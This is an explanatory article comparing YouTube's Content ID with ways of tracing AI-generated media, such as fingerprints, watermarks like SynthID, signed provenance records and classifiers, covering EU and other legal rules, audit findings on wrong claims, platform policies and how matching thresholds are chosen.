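# Tracing AI-generated media that people edit: what Content ID and similar systems teach

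## How Content ID works, and what is now asked of AI-generated media

Content identification is the automatic recognition of known works in files that people upload to the internet. The best-known system is Content ID, which YouTube has run since 2007. Record labels, film studios and broadcasters give YouTube copies of their works, and software checks new uploads against them. When part of an upload matches a work, the work's owner can block the video, collect its advertising income, or leave it up and track its viewing figures.

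Companies that run image, audio and text generators now have a related problem. People crop, compress and repost the billions of items these generators produce, and since August 2026 European law has required the companies to make their output recognisable to software. Content ID has been recognising altered files for nearly two decades, including files changed innocently and files changed to avoid detection. How much of that experience applies to AI-generated media depends on how each kind of system works, and the systems differ more than the shared terms "detection" and "matching" suggest.

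### One upload, from reference file to claim

A record label that wants to find its songs on YouTube signs an agreement with YouTube and delivers a reference file for each song, along with the title and who owns which rights. YouTube computes a fingerprint from each file, a compact description of the content that stays nearly the same when somebody edits the file. YouTube stores the fingerprints of all its partners' works in a reference database.

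When somebody uploads a holiday video with one of the songs playing under it, YouTube's software compares the upload with the database and finds a match, meaning that the file fits a reference. The match does not show whether an uploader has a licence or is quoting a few bars in a review that the law permits. Content ID still files a claim, which is the label's assertion that the upload contains its work, and nobody at the label has to look at the video first. According to YouTube's copyright transparency report for late 2022, a potential claim goes into a queue for human review only when the software is uncertain.

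Content ID then applies the policy that the label chose beforehand, which is to block the video, take its advertising money ("monetise"), or track its views. Policies can vary by country, so the same video may earn money for the label in one place and be unavailable in another. Owners monetised over 90% of claims in 2025, according to YouTube figures reported by the copyright news site TorrentFreak in *YouTube Processed 2.5 Billion Content ID Copyright Claims in 2025*.

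A claim is milder than a copyright removal request, which asks YouTube to take the video down and can lead to a "strike", a formal penalty against the uploader's account. Claims affect the video but usually not the channel, according to YouTube's *Learn about Content ID claims*. According to the same page, YouTube blocks any one-to-three-minute Short (its vertical video format) with an active claim, whatever policy the owner preset. Uploaders can dispute a claim they think is wrong, and they did so for about half a percent of the claims made in 2025.

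Content ID also misses some uses because they are too brief, and others because uploaders shift the pitch of the audio, mirror the picture or put a frame around it to avoid detection. Many partners can therefore file claims by hand. YouTube counted 3.7 million manual claims in the second half of 2023, compared with just over a billion automatic ones.

### Why YouTube built it, and who may use it

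American copyright law did not require any of this. Under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998, a site that stores its users' uploads is not liable for their infringements if it meets certain conditions, a protection known as a safe harbour. The main conditions are that it acts promptly when an owner reports a copy and does not knowingly leave infringing material up. The site does not have to search for infringements to qualify, so finding copies was left mostly to the owners.

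Viacom, the media group that owned MTV and Paramount, challenged that position in March 2007 by suing YouTube for more than a billion dollars. It argued that YouTube knew of infringement on a huge scale, profited from it, and had therefore lost the safe harbour. YouTube introduced its matching system that October, while the suit was pending. A district court ruled for YouTube in 2010. An appeals court later revived part of the case, but the district court ruled for YouTube again in 2013, and the companies settled in 2014.

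So Content ID developed as a private arrangement on top of the statute. Large copyright owners got an automatic search and a share of the income, and YouTube could keep popular videos online and sell advertising against them. By December 2024, owners had received more than $12 billion in advertising revenue through the system. That money probably explains much of why the system has lasted, and AI tracing has no obvious equivalent.

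YouTube does not offer the bargain to everyone. It runs three tools, and the most powerful has the fewest users. The numbers in this table are for 2025 and come from TorrentFreak.

| Tool | Who may use it | What the tool does | Rights holders who used it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Webform | Anyone with a YouTube account | Sends YouTube a request to remove a particular video | 295,531 |
| Copyright Match Tool | Channels in YouTube's revenue-sharing programme, and people who have filed a valid removal request | Lists likely copies; the owner decides what to do about each | 173,338 |
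| Content ID | Rights holders whom YouTube has approved | Claims matching videos automatically and applies the preset policy | 4,454, of 7,626 approved |

An applicant for Content ID has to show that people repost its work on a large scale, that it understands copyright, and that it has the staff to run a complicated system. Smaller creators can go through a service provider that manages rights for many clients. The number of approved partners has been falling since late 2022, when it was over 9,000. YouTube gives no specific reason for the latest fall, but says it regularly reviews whether partners need the tool and may move some to a simpler one.

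YouTube says it restricts access to Content ID because one bad reference file can affect thousands of videos, while a mistaken removal request affects only one or a handful. It cites a news channel that submitted public-domain NASA footage of a Mars rover as its own, after which Content ID claimed other channels' videos of the same footage, including NASA's. YouTube also points to its open webform, where its reviewers judged that more than 6% of removal requests in 2025 were probably false assertions of ownership, over ten times the rate in its other removal tools. This comparison suggests that open access attracts abuse, but it doesn't measure abuse of Content ID, which files claims rather than removal requests.

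Those 4,454 active rights holders made 2,502,941,368 claims in 2025, 14% more than the year before and 99.48% of all copyright actions on the site. That is about 560,000 claims per rights holder. YouTube's *Access for all, a balanced ecosystem, and powerful tools* reported 722 million claims for the first half of 2021. Manual claims made up only 0.31% of the total in 2024, according to TorrentFreak's *YouTube Processed 2.2 Billion Content ID Copyright Claims in 2024*.

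Several other systems, like Content ID, can recognise media only if somebody has already found or supplied the original. Audible Magic, an American company, licenses audio matching to platforms that do not want to build their own. Shazam, a phone app owned by Apple, identifies a song from a few seconds of sound recorded in a noisy room. Technology companies and child-protection organisations share lists of hashes (short codes computed from files) of known child sexual abuse images, and platforms check uploads against them. The Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism, an industry body, maintains a similar list for terrorist material.

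### Three ways to trace AI output, and one way to guess

A company that runs a generator can copy Content ID's method fairly directly. It computes and stores a fingerprint of everything the generator makes, then later compares a suspect file with the stored fingerprints. This doesn't change the file. But the company has to keep a permanent and very large record of what its customers made, which raises privacy questions.

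The company can instead put a watermark into the content, which is a signal that people cannot perceive but a matching detector can read. SynthID, Google DeepMind's watermark, is embedded in the pixels of images and video and in the frequency components of audio. Because the signal is part of the picture or sound, it is copied along with them, even in a screenshot.

The remaining method is a signed provenance record, which states a file's origin and edits. Its cryptographic signature lets anyone check who signed it and whether it has changed since. The main standard is C2PA, named after the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, and products show the records to users as Content Credentials. A record can hold much more information than a watermark, including the tool used, the date and each editing step. But it is stored in the file's metadata rather than in the content itself,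 so a screenshot does not preserve it.

Fingerprints, watermarks and signed records work only if the generator's operator did something when the file was made or soon after. A classifier needs no such cooperation, which is its main attraction. It is software that learns from examples what machine-made media tend to look or sound like. It has no definite mark to look for, so it estimates from style and statistical traces whether a new file is machine-made. *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026), the EU's guide to complying with its marking rules, classed "forensic" detection of unmarked files as not yet mature enough to meet the legal standard.

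In fingerprint comparison, watermark detection and classification, the software computes a score and reports a match only when the score passes a threshold that someone has chosen. The true positive rate is the share reported as matches among files that should match, and the false positive rate is the same share among files that should not. Lowering the threshold raises both rates, or at best leaves one unchanged. A signed record involves no such score, since its signature either verifies or fails.

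Edits change the scores. People make ordinary edits, such as compression, cropping or screenshots, without thinking about detection, and make adversarial edits to defeat the detector. Removal is an adversarial edit that stops marked or registered content from matching. Forgery makes a file match a mark or reference that it should not match. A forged AI watermark can make a photographer's genuine picture appear synthetic, which is a different harm from a platform failing to detect a synthetic picture.

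### SynthID and its public detector

Of these methods, watermarking has reached the largest published scale. According to company figures reported in *Google opens SynthID Detector to all to spot AI images, video, audio* (Constantin, 2026), Google has put SynthID into more than 180 billion images and videos since 2023, and into 240,000 years' worth of audio. In May 2026 the totals were just over 100 billion items and 60,000 years. These totals do not measure how many of the files still carry a readable mark after a few months of circulation.

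Other companies have adopted the same watermark. *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice* (Massin, 2026) lists Apple, Kakao, Nvidia, OpenAI and the voice-generation company ElevenLabs as partners. In May 2025 Google announced a portal for detecting the watermark, but limited it to journalists, researchers and other testers. It opened the portal to the public on 7 October 2026. The portal reads marks from Google, OpenAI, Nvidia and Kakao, with Apple to follow. The earlier checkers are more limited. Simons (2026) points out in *Google's cross-model AI detection tool is finally available for all* that the Gemini app recognises only Google's marks, and OpenAI's verification page only those from OpenAI's tools.

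A visitor signs in with a Google, Apple or OpenAI account and uploads an image, video or audio file. Simons asked Google about other ways to sign in and learned that there are none. "Watermark detected" means that a participating AI model probably generated or edited the file. For video and audio, the portal also flags the segments that carry the watermark. "Watermark not detected" means that the software found no confident signal, which does not rule out AI. The file may come from a generator outside the scheme, it may have been made before the generator's developer joined, or heavy editing may have removed the watermark.

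The portal has daily limits and bars bulk checking by software, so a platform cannot run its uploads through it. Rijo (2026), in *Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies*, found in the documentation that Google deletes each upload once the result is back but keeps a signature of the file for 24 hours. Google also acknowledges there that in very rare cases the detector reports a mark in a file that never had one, but it gives no error rates, so "very rare" is hard to interpret. Google's checks in Search, Chrome and the Gemini app handle more than a million requests a day. If most of those files were unmarked, even one false report in ten thousand would mean close to a hundred a day.

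### What the law requires

In the European Union, Article 50(2) of the AI Act requires providers of systems that generate audio, images, video or text to mark the output in a machine-readable format, so that software can detect it as artificially generated or manipulated. Providers must use marking methods that are effective, interoperable, robust and reliable, "as far as this is technically feasible". Article 50(4) requires deployers, the organisations that use such systems, to disclose deepfakes and some AI-written text on matters of public interest.

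The duties took effect on 2 August 2026. Generators already on the market by then had until 2 December to comply with the marking rule. The law firm Ropes & Gray attributes this extra time to the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that the EU adopted in June. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, according to *The EU's AI Transparency Code of Practice, Explained* (Garina, 2026). The rules also apply to a company outside the EU if people use its system's output in the EU.

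Article 50 does not specify what counts as robust or reliable, but the Code of Practice partly does. Independent experts wrote the code, and signing it is voluntary. The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have accepted it as an adequate way to demonstrate compliance (European Commission, *Commission publishes guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers*, 2026). About 190 organisations had signed by the end of July, and the European Commission (2026) lists Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI among those that signed the section for providers.

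The Code's central requirement is that signatories mark content with both digitally signed metadata and an imperceptible watermark, because Bontcheva and colleagues found that no single technique yet meets all four legal requirements for most content. Metadata can hold detailed information but is easy to remove, while a watermark is harder to remove but holds little information. Free-form text cannot carry metadata, so it needs only a watermark. This is compulsory above 200 tokens (the word fragments in which language models handle text), or perhaps 150 English words, even though, according to the Code, watermarks may be less reliable in short passages. Companies have begun to act on this. Anthropic has announced watermarks for text from its Claude models, and OpenAI started watermarking ChatGPT's text in October 2026.

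Signatories may add logging or stored fingerprints, the method closest to Content ID, but may not rely on these alone. A company can use a different technique, even a single one, if it proves to the authorities that the technique performs at least as well as the two layers. There are no recognised benchmarks yet, so for now the proof consists largely of the company's own documented tests, which regulators can review. This is a weak point, and it means that buyers can learn little about measured performance from a claim of compliance with the Code.

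The Code also requires each signatory to provide a free detector for every kind of mark it uses, open to the general public wherever the public may encounter the content. The detector's result must show whether it is based on metadata, a watermark or something else, and users must be able to download the result in signed form. Regulators, journalists, fact-checkers and researchers get free access with no cap on volume. Google has signed the Code, but its public portal has daily limits, so it will presumably have to give those groups access some other way.

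These duties fall on the makers and users of generators. According to the draft guidelines that Garina analysed, the duties generally do not cover platforms that only host other people's AI content, though the Code encourages platforms to preserve the metadata. With Content ID, the platform does the searching. In Europe, the site where most people see a file may not check for the generator's marks, even if they are intact.

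California and China go further on this point. California's AI Transparency Act requires providers of generators with more than a million monthly users to put hidden disclosures into images, video and audio and to offer a free detection tool. Lawmakers moved its start to 2 August 2026 and added duties for large platforms from 2027. China's labelling measures, in force since September 2025, require both visible labels and hidden labels in the metadata, and require platforms to check uploads for the hidden ones.

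### A work or an origin

Content ID searches for copies of particular works. The owner of a song, for example, supplies a copy to find out where else it appears. A newly generated AI image usually has no earlier original in any database, and the person looking at it wants to know where it came from. A watermark shows this without any list of works. One detector can serve for all 180 billion of Google's marked items, including those that nobody has reported or registered.

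A generator has to add a watermark before its output circulates. With Content ID, a record label can register a 1965 recording today and find copies that have been online for years, without the cooperation of the people who made them. But no one can add a watermark to the copies of an AI image that are already in circulation, and a watermark detector can't identify images from a generator whose operator declines to mark them, however widely they spread. Stored fingerprints fall between the two approaches, since they are used to find a particular file, as in Content ID, but to establish its origin, as with a watermark. They also require a record of every file.

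A Content ID match also involves a rights holder who chose the consequence in advance, gains from it, and can withdraw the claim if it is mistaken. A SynthID match points to a participating company's software. That company usually has no complaint against the person who posted the file and has set no policy for what should happen to the post, so the platform, newsroom or court has to decide.

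## Deciding what a match proves and what should follow from it

By the time Content ID notifies an uploader of a claim, it has usually settled three questions: whether the upload contains the same content as the reference file, whether the claimant holds the rights to that content, and whether anything should happen to the video. Comparing files can answer only the first question. Content ID takes the answer about rights from the ownership data that the partner supplied with the reference file, and the answer about consequences from the partner's preset policy.

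### A correct match and a correct judgement

Weinberg (2020) helped to host a law school panel at which two musical experts explained how they analyse songs in copyright lawsuits. The experts played short clips, some from the released recordings and some from versions stripped down to particular musical elements. Content ID correctly recognised the songs, and the video ended up blocked. The hosts had disputed the claims because they were confident that the clips were fair use, the American doctrine that permits some copying for purposes such as teaching and criticism. A court might or might not have agreed, but the audio alone could not settle the question, because the same ten seconds of a song can infringe copyright in one video and be lawful in another.

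Ownership data can be wrong or out of date even when a match is correct. Techdirt's *Universal Music Claims Copyright Over Newly Public Domain* (2019) describes a video that the journalist Glenn Fleishman posted of friends and family singing "Yes! We Have No Bananas" at a New Year's Eve party. The song's American copyright had expired on 1 January 2019, and Fleishman noted in the title that it was now in the public domain, but Universal Music claimed the video anyway. YouTube acknowledged in its transparency report for the first half of 2021 that reference files can carry flawed or conflicting ownership data, although it was mainly describing the trouble this causes between partners.

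Sometimes the match itself is wrong. Classical music is especially prone to this because two copyrights can apply to one performance. Anyone may play Bach's cello suites, which are free of copyright, but Sony owns Yo-Yo Ma's recordings of them. Two cellists who play the same notes at about the same speed produce fairly similar audio. *Classical Musicians v. Copyright Bots* (Berkowitz, 2022) reports that automated systems often mistake a musician's own performance for a copyrighted recording. In 2018, the pianist James Rhodes posted a video to Facebook of himself playing part of a Bach partita in a living room, and Sony claimed it. The Daily Herald, an Illinois newspaper, mentions this case and another from the same year, in which the musician Sebastian Tomczak received several copyright claims against ten hours of white noise. The software may have worked as designed in Tomczak's case, since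 one stretch of white noise does resemble another. That resemblance is a good reason not to accept white noise as a reference file.

A better fingerprint would have prevented Rhodes's problem, but not Fleishman's or the law school's. Fleishman needed someone to correct an ownership record, and the law school needed someone to watch the video and consider how the law applied to it.

### What happened when researchers uploaded test videos

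To measure how often Content ID reaches the wrong result, Bechtold, Arnorsson and Peukert (2025), in *Out of Tune?*, uploaded several thousand videos to YouTube in private mode, covering different types of copyrighted works, and compared the system's response with what copyright called for. They report a 45% rate of over-enforcement (flagging videos it should not have) and a 45% rate of under-enforcement (failing to flag videos it should have).

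If the researchers had uploaded 1,000 protected videos and 1,000 that nobody was entitled to claim, Content ID would at those rates have flagged 550 of the protected videos and 450 of the others. That is only slightly better than tossing a coin to decide whether a video infringes copyright. Yet the researchers describe the matching technology as advanced and attribute the errors mainly to YouTube's rules about who may use it.

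The wrongly flagged videos came largely from "copyright trolls", people who claim works they don't own. If a troll registers a public-domain recording as a reference file, uploads of that recording will match it, and better software will only match them more reliably. Many of the missed videos were probably missed because rights holders lacked access to the system. An independent label that YouTube hasn't approved, and that has no service provider to act for it, has no files in the reference database, so the software has nothing to compare an upload with. Bechtold and colleagues found that major labels used Content ID more effectively than independent ones and got better enforcement as a result.

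We can't apply the 45% figure to the 2.5 billion claims that Content ID makes each year, because the researchers chose what to upload. Ordinary uploaders presumably use a lot of recent, popular music, and the label that claims such a song usually does own it. The very low dispute rate, by contrast, probably understates how often claims are wrong, because many people who receive a wrong claim never contest it. Private uploads also test only the automatic part of the system. A label's staff can't find a private video and claim it by hand, but they might have caught some of the missed works if the videos had been public.

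Content ID also failed to account for differences in copyright protection between countries, as a smaller test from 2018 may illustrate. Ulrich Kaiser, a German music professor, uploaded a video explaining an educational project, with music playing in the background, and received a claim in less than three minutes. The music was a recording, first published in 1962, of a seventeenth-century piece by Biber, and German law no longer protected recordings of that age. Kaiser then opened a second account called "Labeltest" and uploaded more pre-1963 recordings of music by Bartók, Schubert, Puccini, Wagner and others, and he soon received claims for those too.

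TorrentFreak's *YouTube’s Content-ID Flags Music Prof’s Public Domain Beethoven and Wagner Uploads* blames publishers who had apparently claimed public-domain works. Some claimants may also have held valid rights in other countries, where protection lasts longer, in which case their claims should simply not have covered Germany. Kaiser contested all the claims and got all but two released. The videos stayed online throughout, which looks mild from the platform's side, but YouTube did not let Kaiser publish them under a Creative Commons licence, even after the claimants had given up. That defeated the purpose of the upload, which was to let other teachers reuse the videos.

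*Algorithmic (In)Tolerance* (Berkowitz, 2023) used Beethoven's music in an experiment to try to measure the false positive rates of YouTube's Content ID and Facebook's equivalent, Rights Manager. Errors are easier to recognise with Beethoven because nobody owns his compositions. A claim can be valid only if the upload contains a protected recording or arrangement. Berkowitz recommended changes to both systems' logistics as well as their technology, which fits the audit's finding that software is only part of the problem. Berkowitz says independent artists lose income, have material removed and spend time challenging automated decisions.

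### Block, monetise or track

How much a wrong claim hurts depends on the policy the owner chose. Blocking earns the owner nothing and tracking provides only viewing figures, while monetising brings in money from an audience that somebody else attracted. YouTube says monetising is the most common policy for music, and owners already chose it for about nine in ten claims in 2017.

That audience can be large. Grosse Ruse-Khan (2020), in *Automated Copyright Enforcement Online*, gives the example of a video of a marriage proposal that had an indie-pop song in the background and reached 14 million viewers. An owner who blocked such a video would lose the income and the publicity. YouTube also gains. Grosse Ruse-Khan cites an estimate that the company keeps 40% to 50% of the money from monetised claims, and popular videos attract new users and keep existing ones. This helps explain why Google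 had spent more than $100 million on Content ID by 2018, although the safe harbour did not require it.

The effect on uploaders is more mixed. The video stays up, and YouTube sometimes shares the revenue with the uploader. Someone who posted a wedding video without expecting to earn money from it has little reason to object, even if the claim is wrong. But a professional reviewer or music teacher may lose the income from a week's work.

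Monetisation therefore left rights owners, who are best placed to prevent mistaken claims, with little to lose by making them. A label that wrongly blocks a popular video risks a public row and gains nothing. If it wrongly monetises the video instead, it may well get paid, and it can release the claim if the uploader complains. EFF, the American digital-rights group, objects that this lets owners collect money they could never claim in court. Grosse Ruse-Khan similarly doubts that monetisation has any legal basis where a copyright exception covers the use. The objection is hard to answer for lawful uses, because an uploader whose use is fair owes the owner nothing. When the use is infringing, monetisation is often a good deal for the uploader, since the owner could have insisted on removal.

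The option also changed what creators do before anyone rules on a claim. YouTube lets them mute the song, replace it with one from its own library, or cut out the segment, and any of these clears the claim automatically. Nobody has to decide whether the claim was valid, and a critic who cuts a lawful quotation loses part of the review. Hallinan, Reynolds and Rothenstein (2024), in *Copyright callouts and the promise of creator-driven platform governance*, studied 135 videos in which creators complained publicly about copyright enforcement. Some objected to claims that ignored fair use, and others to claims that they thought had little to do with copyright. We can't estimate from this sample how common such claims are, since people with no complaint don't make these videos.

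Some owners want unlicensed videos removed rather than a share of the advertising revenue. Muzzey (2019), a composer, reported that Content ID found 1,000 videos with his music in the first eight hours, 20,000 after a month, and over 100,000 after six and a half years. About 900 of them were licensed. Many were made by videographers who had taken the music from pirate sites or bought an ordinary download, and whose corporate clients had never asked for proof of a licence. Muzzey uses Content ID "to police" and requests the removal of every unlicensed use. For a composer who sells licences to businesses, a share of the advertising revenue from a corporate video is presumably a poor substitute for the licence fee.

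More rights owners may be turning to takedowns. Tubefilter's *The current reality of rights management and Content ID on YouTube* reports that owners earn less from short videos than from long ones, and increasingly respond with takedowns and strikes. The software's matches may be just as accurate for these owners as for a label that monetises. But each mistake now removes somebody's video, so an error rate that was tolerable with monetisation may be unacceptable with takedowns.

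### What can follow from an AI match

With AI-generated media, the question about content becomes whether the watermark, fingerprint or other trace is really present. Ownership is usually irrelevant, but it matters what the AI tool did, which could be anything from making the entire file to removing a speck of dust.

When there is no owner to set a policy or collect the advertising money, a platform has roughly five options, and a match alone is not enough to justify most of them.

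| Consequence | What the platform needs besides the match | What a mistake does |
|---|---|---|
| Label the file | Evidence of how much the tool did, if the label goes beyond "AI involved" | Makes genuine work look synthetic |
| Exclude it from recommendations | A published rule that covers this kind of AI use | Costs the creator an audience, perhaps without the creator noticing |
| Withhold payment | Evidence of fraud or of a breach of the payment terms | Takes income the creator has earned |
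| Remove it | Evidence that it breaks the law or the platform's rules | Takes lawful work offline |
| Keep the result for investigators | A reason to store it and a date for deleting it | Does little immediate harm, but leaves a wrong record about a person |

Deezer, a French music-streaming service, uses the first four. It relies on a classifier that detects the usually inaudible artefacts that music generators such as Suno and Udio leave in their audio. According to Deezer's *AI music has surpassed 50% of new music uploads* (2026), the classifier misses about two in 1,000 AI-generated tracks and wrongly flags fewer than one in 10,000 human-made ones. These are the company's own figures, and it sells the tool to other businesses.

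Deezer has labelled fully AI-generated music since June 2025. It labels whole albums, which it says reduces errors, presumably because several tracks provide better evidence than one. Deezer also keeps the flagged tracks out of its algorithmic recommendations and editorial playlists. *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (Wendel, 2026) reports that it had excluded more than 42 million of them by August 2026. In October Deezer announced a switch, due before the end of the year, that will also let listeners hide AI-generated tracks, albums and the related artists from their search results. This leaves part of the decision to the listener. In a 2025 survey that Deezer commissioned, 45% of people who stream music wanted such a filter.

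Deezer withholds royalties for streams that it finds to be fraudulent, whether or not the music is AI-generated. It does not withhold them just because its classifier has flagged a track. Up to 85% of the streams of fully AI-generated tracks in 2025 were fraudulent, compared with 8% of streams across the whole catalogue. If Deezer treated the AI flag as proof of fraud and stopped paying for all flagged tracks, it would also withhold royalties for the remaining 15% or more of those streams, which it has not found to be fraudulent.

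In July 2026 Deezer said it would go further and remove AI-generated tracks that were used for streaming fraud or that nobody had streamed for at least six months. The fraud rule relies on separate evidence about the streams, but the rule about unstreamed tracks is more doubtful. Deezer attributes AI music's small share of streams, between 1% and 3%, to excluding it from recommendations. If the classifier flags a musician's album by mistake, the album will therefore reach fewer listeners, and it may go six months without a stream partly because of the flag. Deezer could then remove human-made music because of one wrong match, even though it has no general rule against AI music.

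Spotify has put more weight on disclosure. In August 2026 it asked creators to label AI-generated songs, and its AI Credits feature lets artists state how they used AI. Fortune (2026) quotes the company as saying that there is "a broad spectrum in how artists use AI", but that it can help to determine whether a profile represents an actual human. The Velvet Sundown, which drew a large audience in 2025, would presumably fail that test because it was a fake band with AI-generated photos of its imaginary members. Whether there is a person behind a profile is a narrower question than how much of a song is artificial, and a platform has a better chance of answering it. Relying on artists to disclose their use of AI has a weakness, though, because people running fraudulent accounts have every reason to stay silent.

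### Wholly generated or merely edited

Deezer avoids some of the hardest cases by labeling only fully AI-generated music. This is harder with photographs, because ordinary editing programs now include generative tools, which photographers use for small repairs.

Meta ran into this problem in spring 2024, when it began to label images on Facebook, Instagram and Threads "Made with AI" if it found industry-standard AI indicators in their metadata. Photographers soon complained that the label appeared on real photographs they had only retouched. Some editing software added the same kind of indicator after a minor repair as after a much larger change. The mistake was in the label's wording, since most people would take "Made with AI" to mean that the image was made without a camera or a real scene. A more accurate detector would not have helped, because Meta had read the indicators correctly.

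Meta changed the label to "AI info" in July 2024, explaining that the old one had not always matched people's expectations or given enough context. The new wording was safer, mainly because it conveyed so little information. In September, Meta kept the label in plain view on content it detected as AI-generated, but moved it into the post's menu for content that people had only edited with AI.

Similarly, the EU's AI Act doesn't require marking where a tool only assists with standard editing or doesn't substantially alter the material the user put in. But a company may find it simpler to mark everything its tools produce, so a platform can't assume that a marked file has changed substantially.

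Suppose a photographer takes a picture of a flooded high street, uses one of Google's generative tools to erase a litter bin, and sends the result to a newspaper. The picture editor uploads it to Google's public detector, which reports a SynthID watermark. The detector could have reported the same thing if somebody had typed "flooded high street" into an image generator and no flood had happened. If the watermark is about equally readable in both cases, finding it doesn't help the editor tell a retouched photograph from an invented scene.

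The newspaper has good evidence for this label:

> A Google AI tool probably generated or edited all or part of this image.

It does not have evidence for this one:

> AI-generated image.

The word "fake" would be worse still, because the flood was real. Even the cautious label assumes that the detector made no error and that nobody forged the mark.

To say anything more specific, the newspaper needs more than the watermark. If the file still has a valid signed provenance record that lists a camera capture followed by a generative edit, the label "Photograph, edited with AI" would be reasonable. The photographer could also supply the original, and the editor could compare the two pictures and see that only the bin has gone. The newspaper's own rules would then determine whether that matters. A watermark detector might return the same result for the removal of a litter bin, which many people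 would forgive, as for the removal of a police officer, which far fewer would.

Readers may have little else to go on. Google announced in August 2026 that it would let users remove the visible watermarks from AI content, while keeping the invisible SynthID mark (Bonk, 2026, *Google Will Now Allow Users To Remove Visible Watermarks From AI Content*). Someone who sees the flood picture without a visible mark, and doesn't check it with a detector, will depend on what the newspaper or platform writes beside it.

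### Choosing the consequence before the threshold

Lowering the match threshold causes more false alarms, and how many are acceptable depends on what each one does to the person affected.

A simple calculation makes the dependence clear. Let *W* be the harm of acting on a file wrongly, *M* the harm of failing to act on one when the platform should have, and *p* the probability that action is justified. Acting is the better choice when the expected harm of leaving the file alone, *pM*, exceeds the expected harm of acting, (1 − *p*)*W*. Rearranged, this means acting only when

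*p* > *W* / (*W* + *M*).

If a wrong label is about as harmful as a missing one, the platform should label a file whenever *p* is above 50%. If wrongly removing a file is nine times as harmful as wrongly leaving it up, it should remove the file only above 90%. And if a mistaken entry in an investigator's file does a quarter of the harm of a missed one, 20% is enough. The ratios here are invented, and people will disagree about the real ones, but a platform that picks a threshold has implicitly chosen a ratio whether it meant to or not. (Turning a detector's score into a probability is a further step, which depends on how common AI-generated files are among those it checks.)

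One detector can therefore serve several purposes with a different threshold for each. Weinberg suggested something like this for Content ID after Rumblefish, a music-licensing company, claimed music in a Fourth of July video from the electronics firm Adafruit. A free version of the piece also existed, and an uploader was much more likely to have used it than the version Rumblefish represented. Weinberg proposed that a match for such a work should only alert the company, and that the video should be left alone until a person had reviewed it. The software would still find the same matches, but a wrong one would take only a few minutes of an employee's time.

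A threshold chosen for one use can easily be reused for another that it doesn't suit. Billboard, the American music magazine, uses Deezer's classifier to determine which songs in its charts are AI-generated. On Deezer, a false alarm can lose a musician recommendations and perhaps some listeners. In a national chart, one could damage a well-known artist's reputation within a day, so even at the same error rate, Billboard may need to set a higher threshold or call the artist first. Anyone who builds or buys a tracing system should write down what will happen to a matched file before choosing the threshold, and choose it again whenever a new department or customer wants to use the results.

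## Keeping a searchable record of what was generated

Storing fingerprints is the method of tracing AI output most similar to Content ID. A company that runs a generator has an advantage over a record label because every output already passes through its servers, so nobody has to register anything. The hard part is making a fingerprint that still matches a file after editing but doesn't match unrelated files. Engineers do this differently for sound, pictures and text.

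### Sound

Content ID is proprietary, and few audio fingerprinting methods are public. *Adversarial Attacks on Copyright Detection Systems* (Saadatpanah, Shafahi and Goldstein, 2019) builds on one that the team behind Shazam published in 2003.

The software first turns a recording into a spectrogram, a chart of how much energy the sound has at each frequency over time. It keeps only the peaks, the points that are louder than everything around them. Background noise adds new peaks but seldom drowns out the strongest original ones. Changing the volume doesn't move the peaks, and compression mostly removes quieter detail.

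A single peak is not enough to identify a song, since thousands of songs have a peak near 1,200 Hz. Shazam's method therefore pairs each peak with several that follow soon after, and turns each pair into a hash, a short number that encodes the two frequencies and the time between them. If each of these three values has 1,024 possible levels, there are about a billion possible hashes, compared with 1,024 possible values for a single peak. The database lists every hash with the song it came from and when it occurs in that song.

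Suppose that somebody uploads a short clip, and four of its hashes also occur in one stored song:

| Pair of peaks | Time in the clip | Time in the stored song | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.2 s | 59.2 s | 58.0 s |
| B | 2.0 s | 60.0 s | 58.0 s |
| C | 3.1 s | 17.4 s | 14.3 s |
| D | 4.5 s | 62.5 s | 58.0 s |

Pairs A, B and D all fit a clip that starts 58 seconds into the song. Pair C is a coincidence, and coincidences scatter across many time offsets. The software counts how many pairs share the same offset and reports a match if there are enough (in practice far more than three). It can therefore recognize a clip that starts anywhere in the song, even if somebody talks over it, as long as enough pairs still match.

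Changing the pitch moves every frequency, and speeding a song up shortens the time gaps as well, so the hashes change even though a listener still recognises the tune. Rounding compensates only for small shifts. Audible Magic builds its fingerprints from coefficients that summarise the overall shape of the sound spectrum. The company says its standard product tolerates changes of a few percent, and it sells a separate product for larger ones.

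### Pictures

A common kind of perceptual hash describes a whole picture at once. The software shrinks the picture to 32 by 32 pixels, discards the colour, and applies a discrete cosine transform, which rewrites the picture as a sum of wave patterns from broad to fine. It keeps the 64 values for the broadest patterns and writes a 1 for each value above the median and a 0 for each below. To compare two pictures, it counts how many of the 64 bits differ.

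Resizing a picture or saving it at lower quality mainly alters fine detail, which the hash doesn't capture, so only a few bits change. A heavy crop moves everything in the frame, and mirroring reverses the layout, so either can make the hash differ from the original's about as much as an unrelated picture's would. An edit that matters a great deal, such as erasing one police officer from a crowded street, may change no bits.

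Learned embeddings give engineers more control over which edits a fingerprint survives. An embedding is a list of numbers that a neural network computes from a file. During training, engineers show the network a picture and an altered copy, and adjust it until the lists for those two are close together and the lists for other pictures are far away. The resulting fingerprint tends to survive the kinds of edits used in training.

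*To Authenticity, and Beyond!* (Collomosse and Parsons, 2024) describes an embedding that Adobe computes every day for many millions of images from its Firefly generator. Adobe trained the network that produces the embedding to ignore resizing and loss of quality but react to editorial changes, so that a doctored image isn't given the original's history. The company searches these embeddings to find the Content Credentials of images that have lost their metadata.

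Deciding which changes a fingerprint should ignore is harder with music. Audible Magic's *Zones of Distinguishability* introduces an embedding that places versions of the same composition near one another, whatever the key, tempo or singer. That suits a publisher looking for unlicensed covers. But if a human band covers an AI-generated song, the embedding should match the band's recording to the AI original, and a platform that used the match to label the recording "AI-generated" would be wrong. A builder has to decide which changes still leave "the same file" before choosing a fingerprint, and keep in mind that people can deliberately attack neural fingerprints.

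### Text

Paraphrasing a text is roughly like re-recording a song, since it can replace most of the wording and keep the meaning. The 2023 survey *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* describes a defence against paraphrasing that Krishna and colleagues proposed that year. The provider of a language model stores every response. When somebody submits a suspect text, the software finds the most similar stored response and reports a match if the similarity exceeds a threshold.

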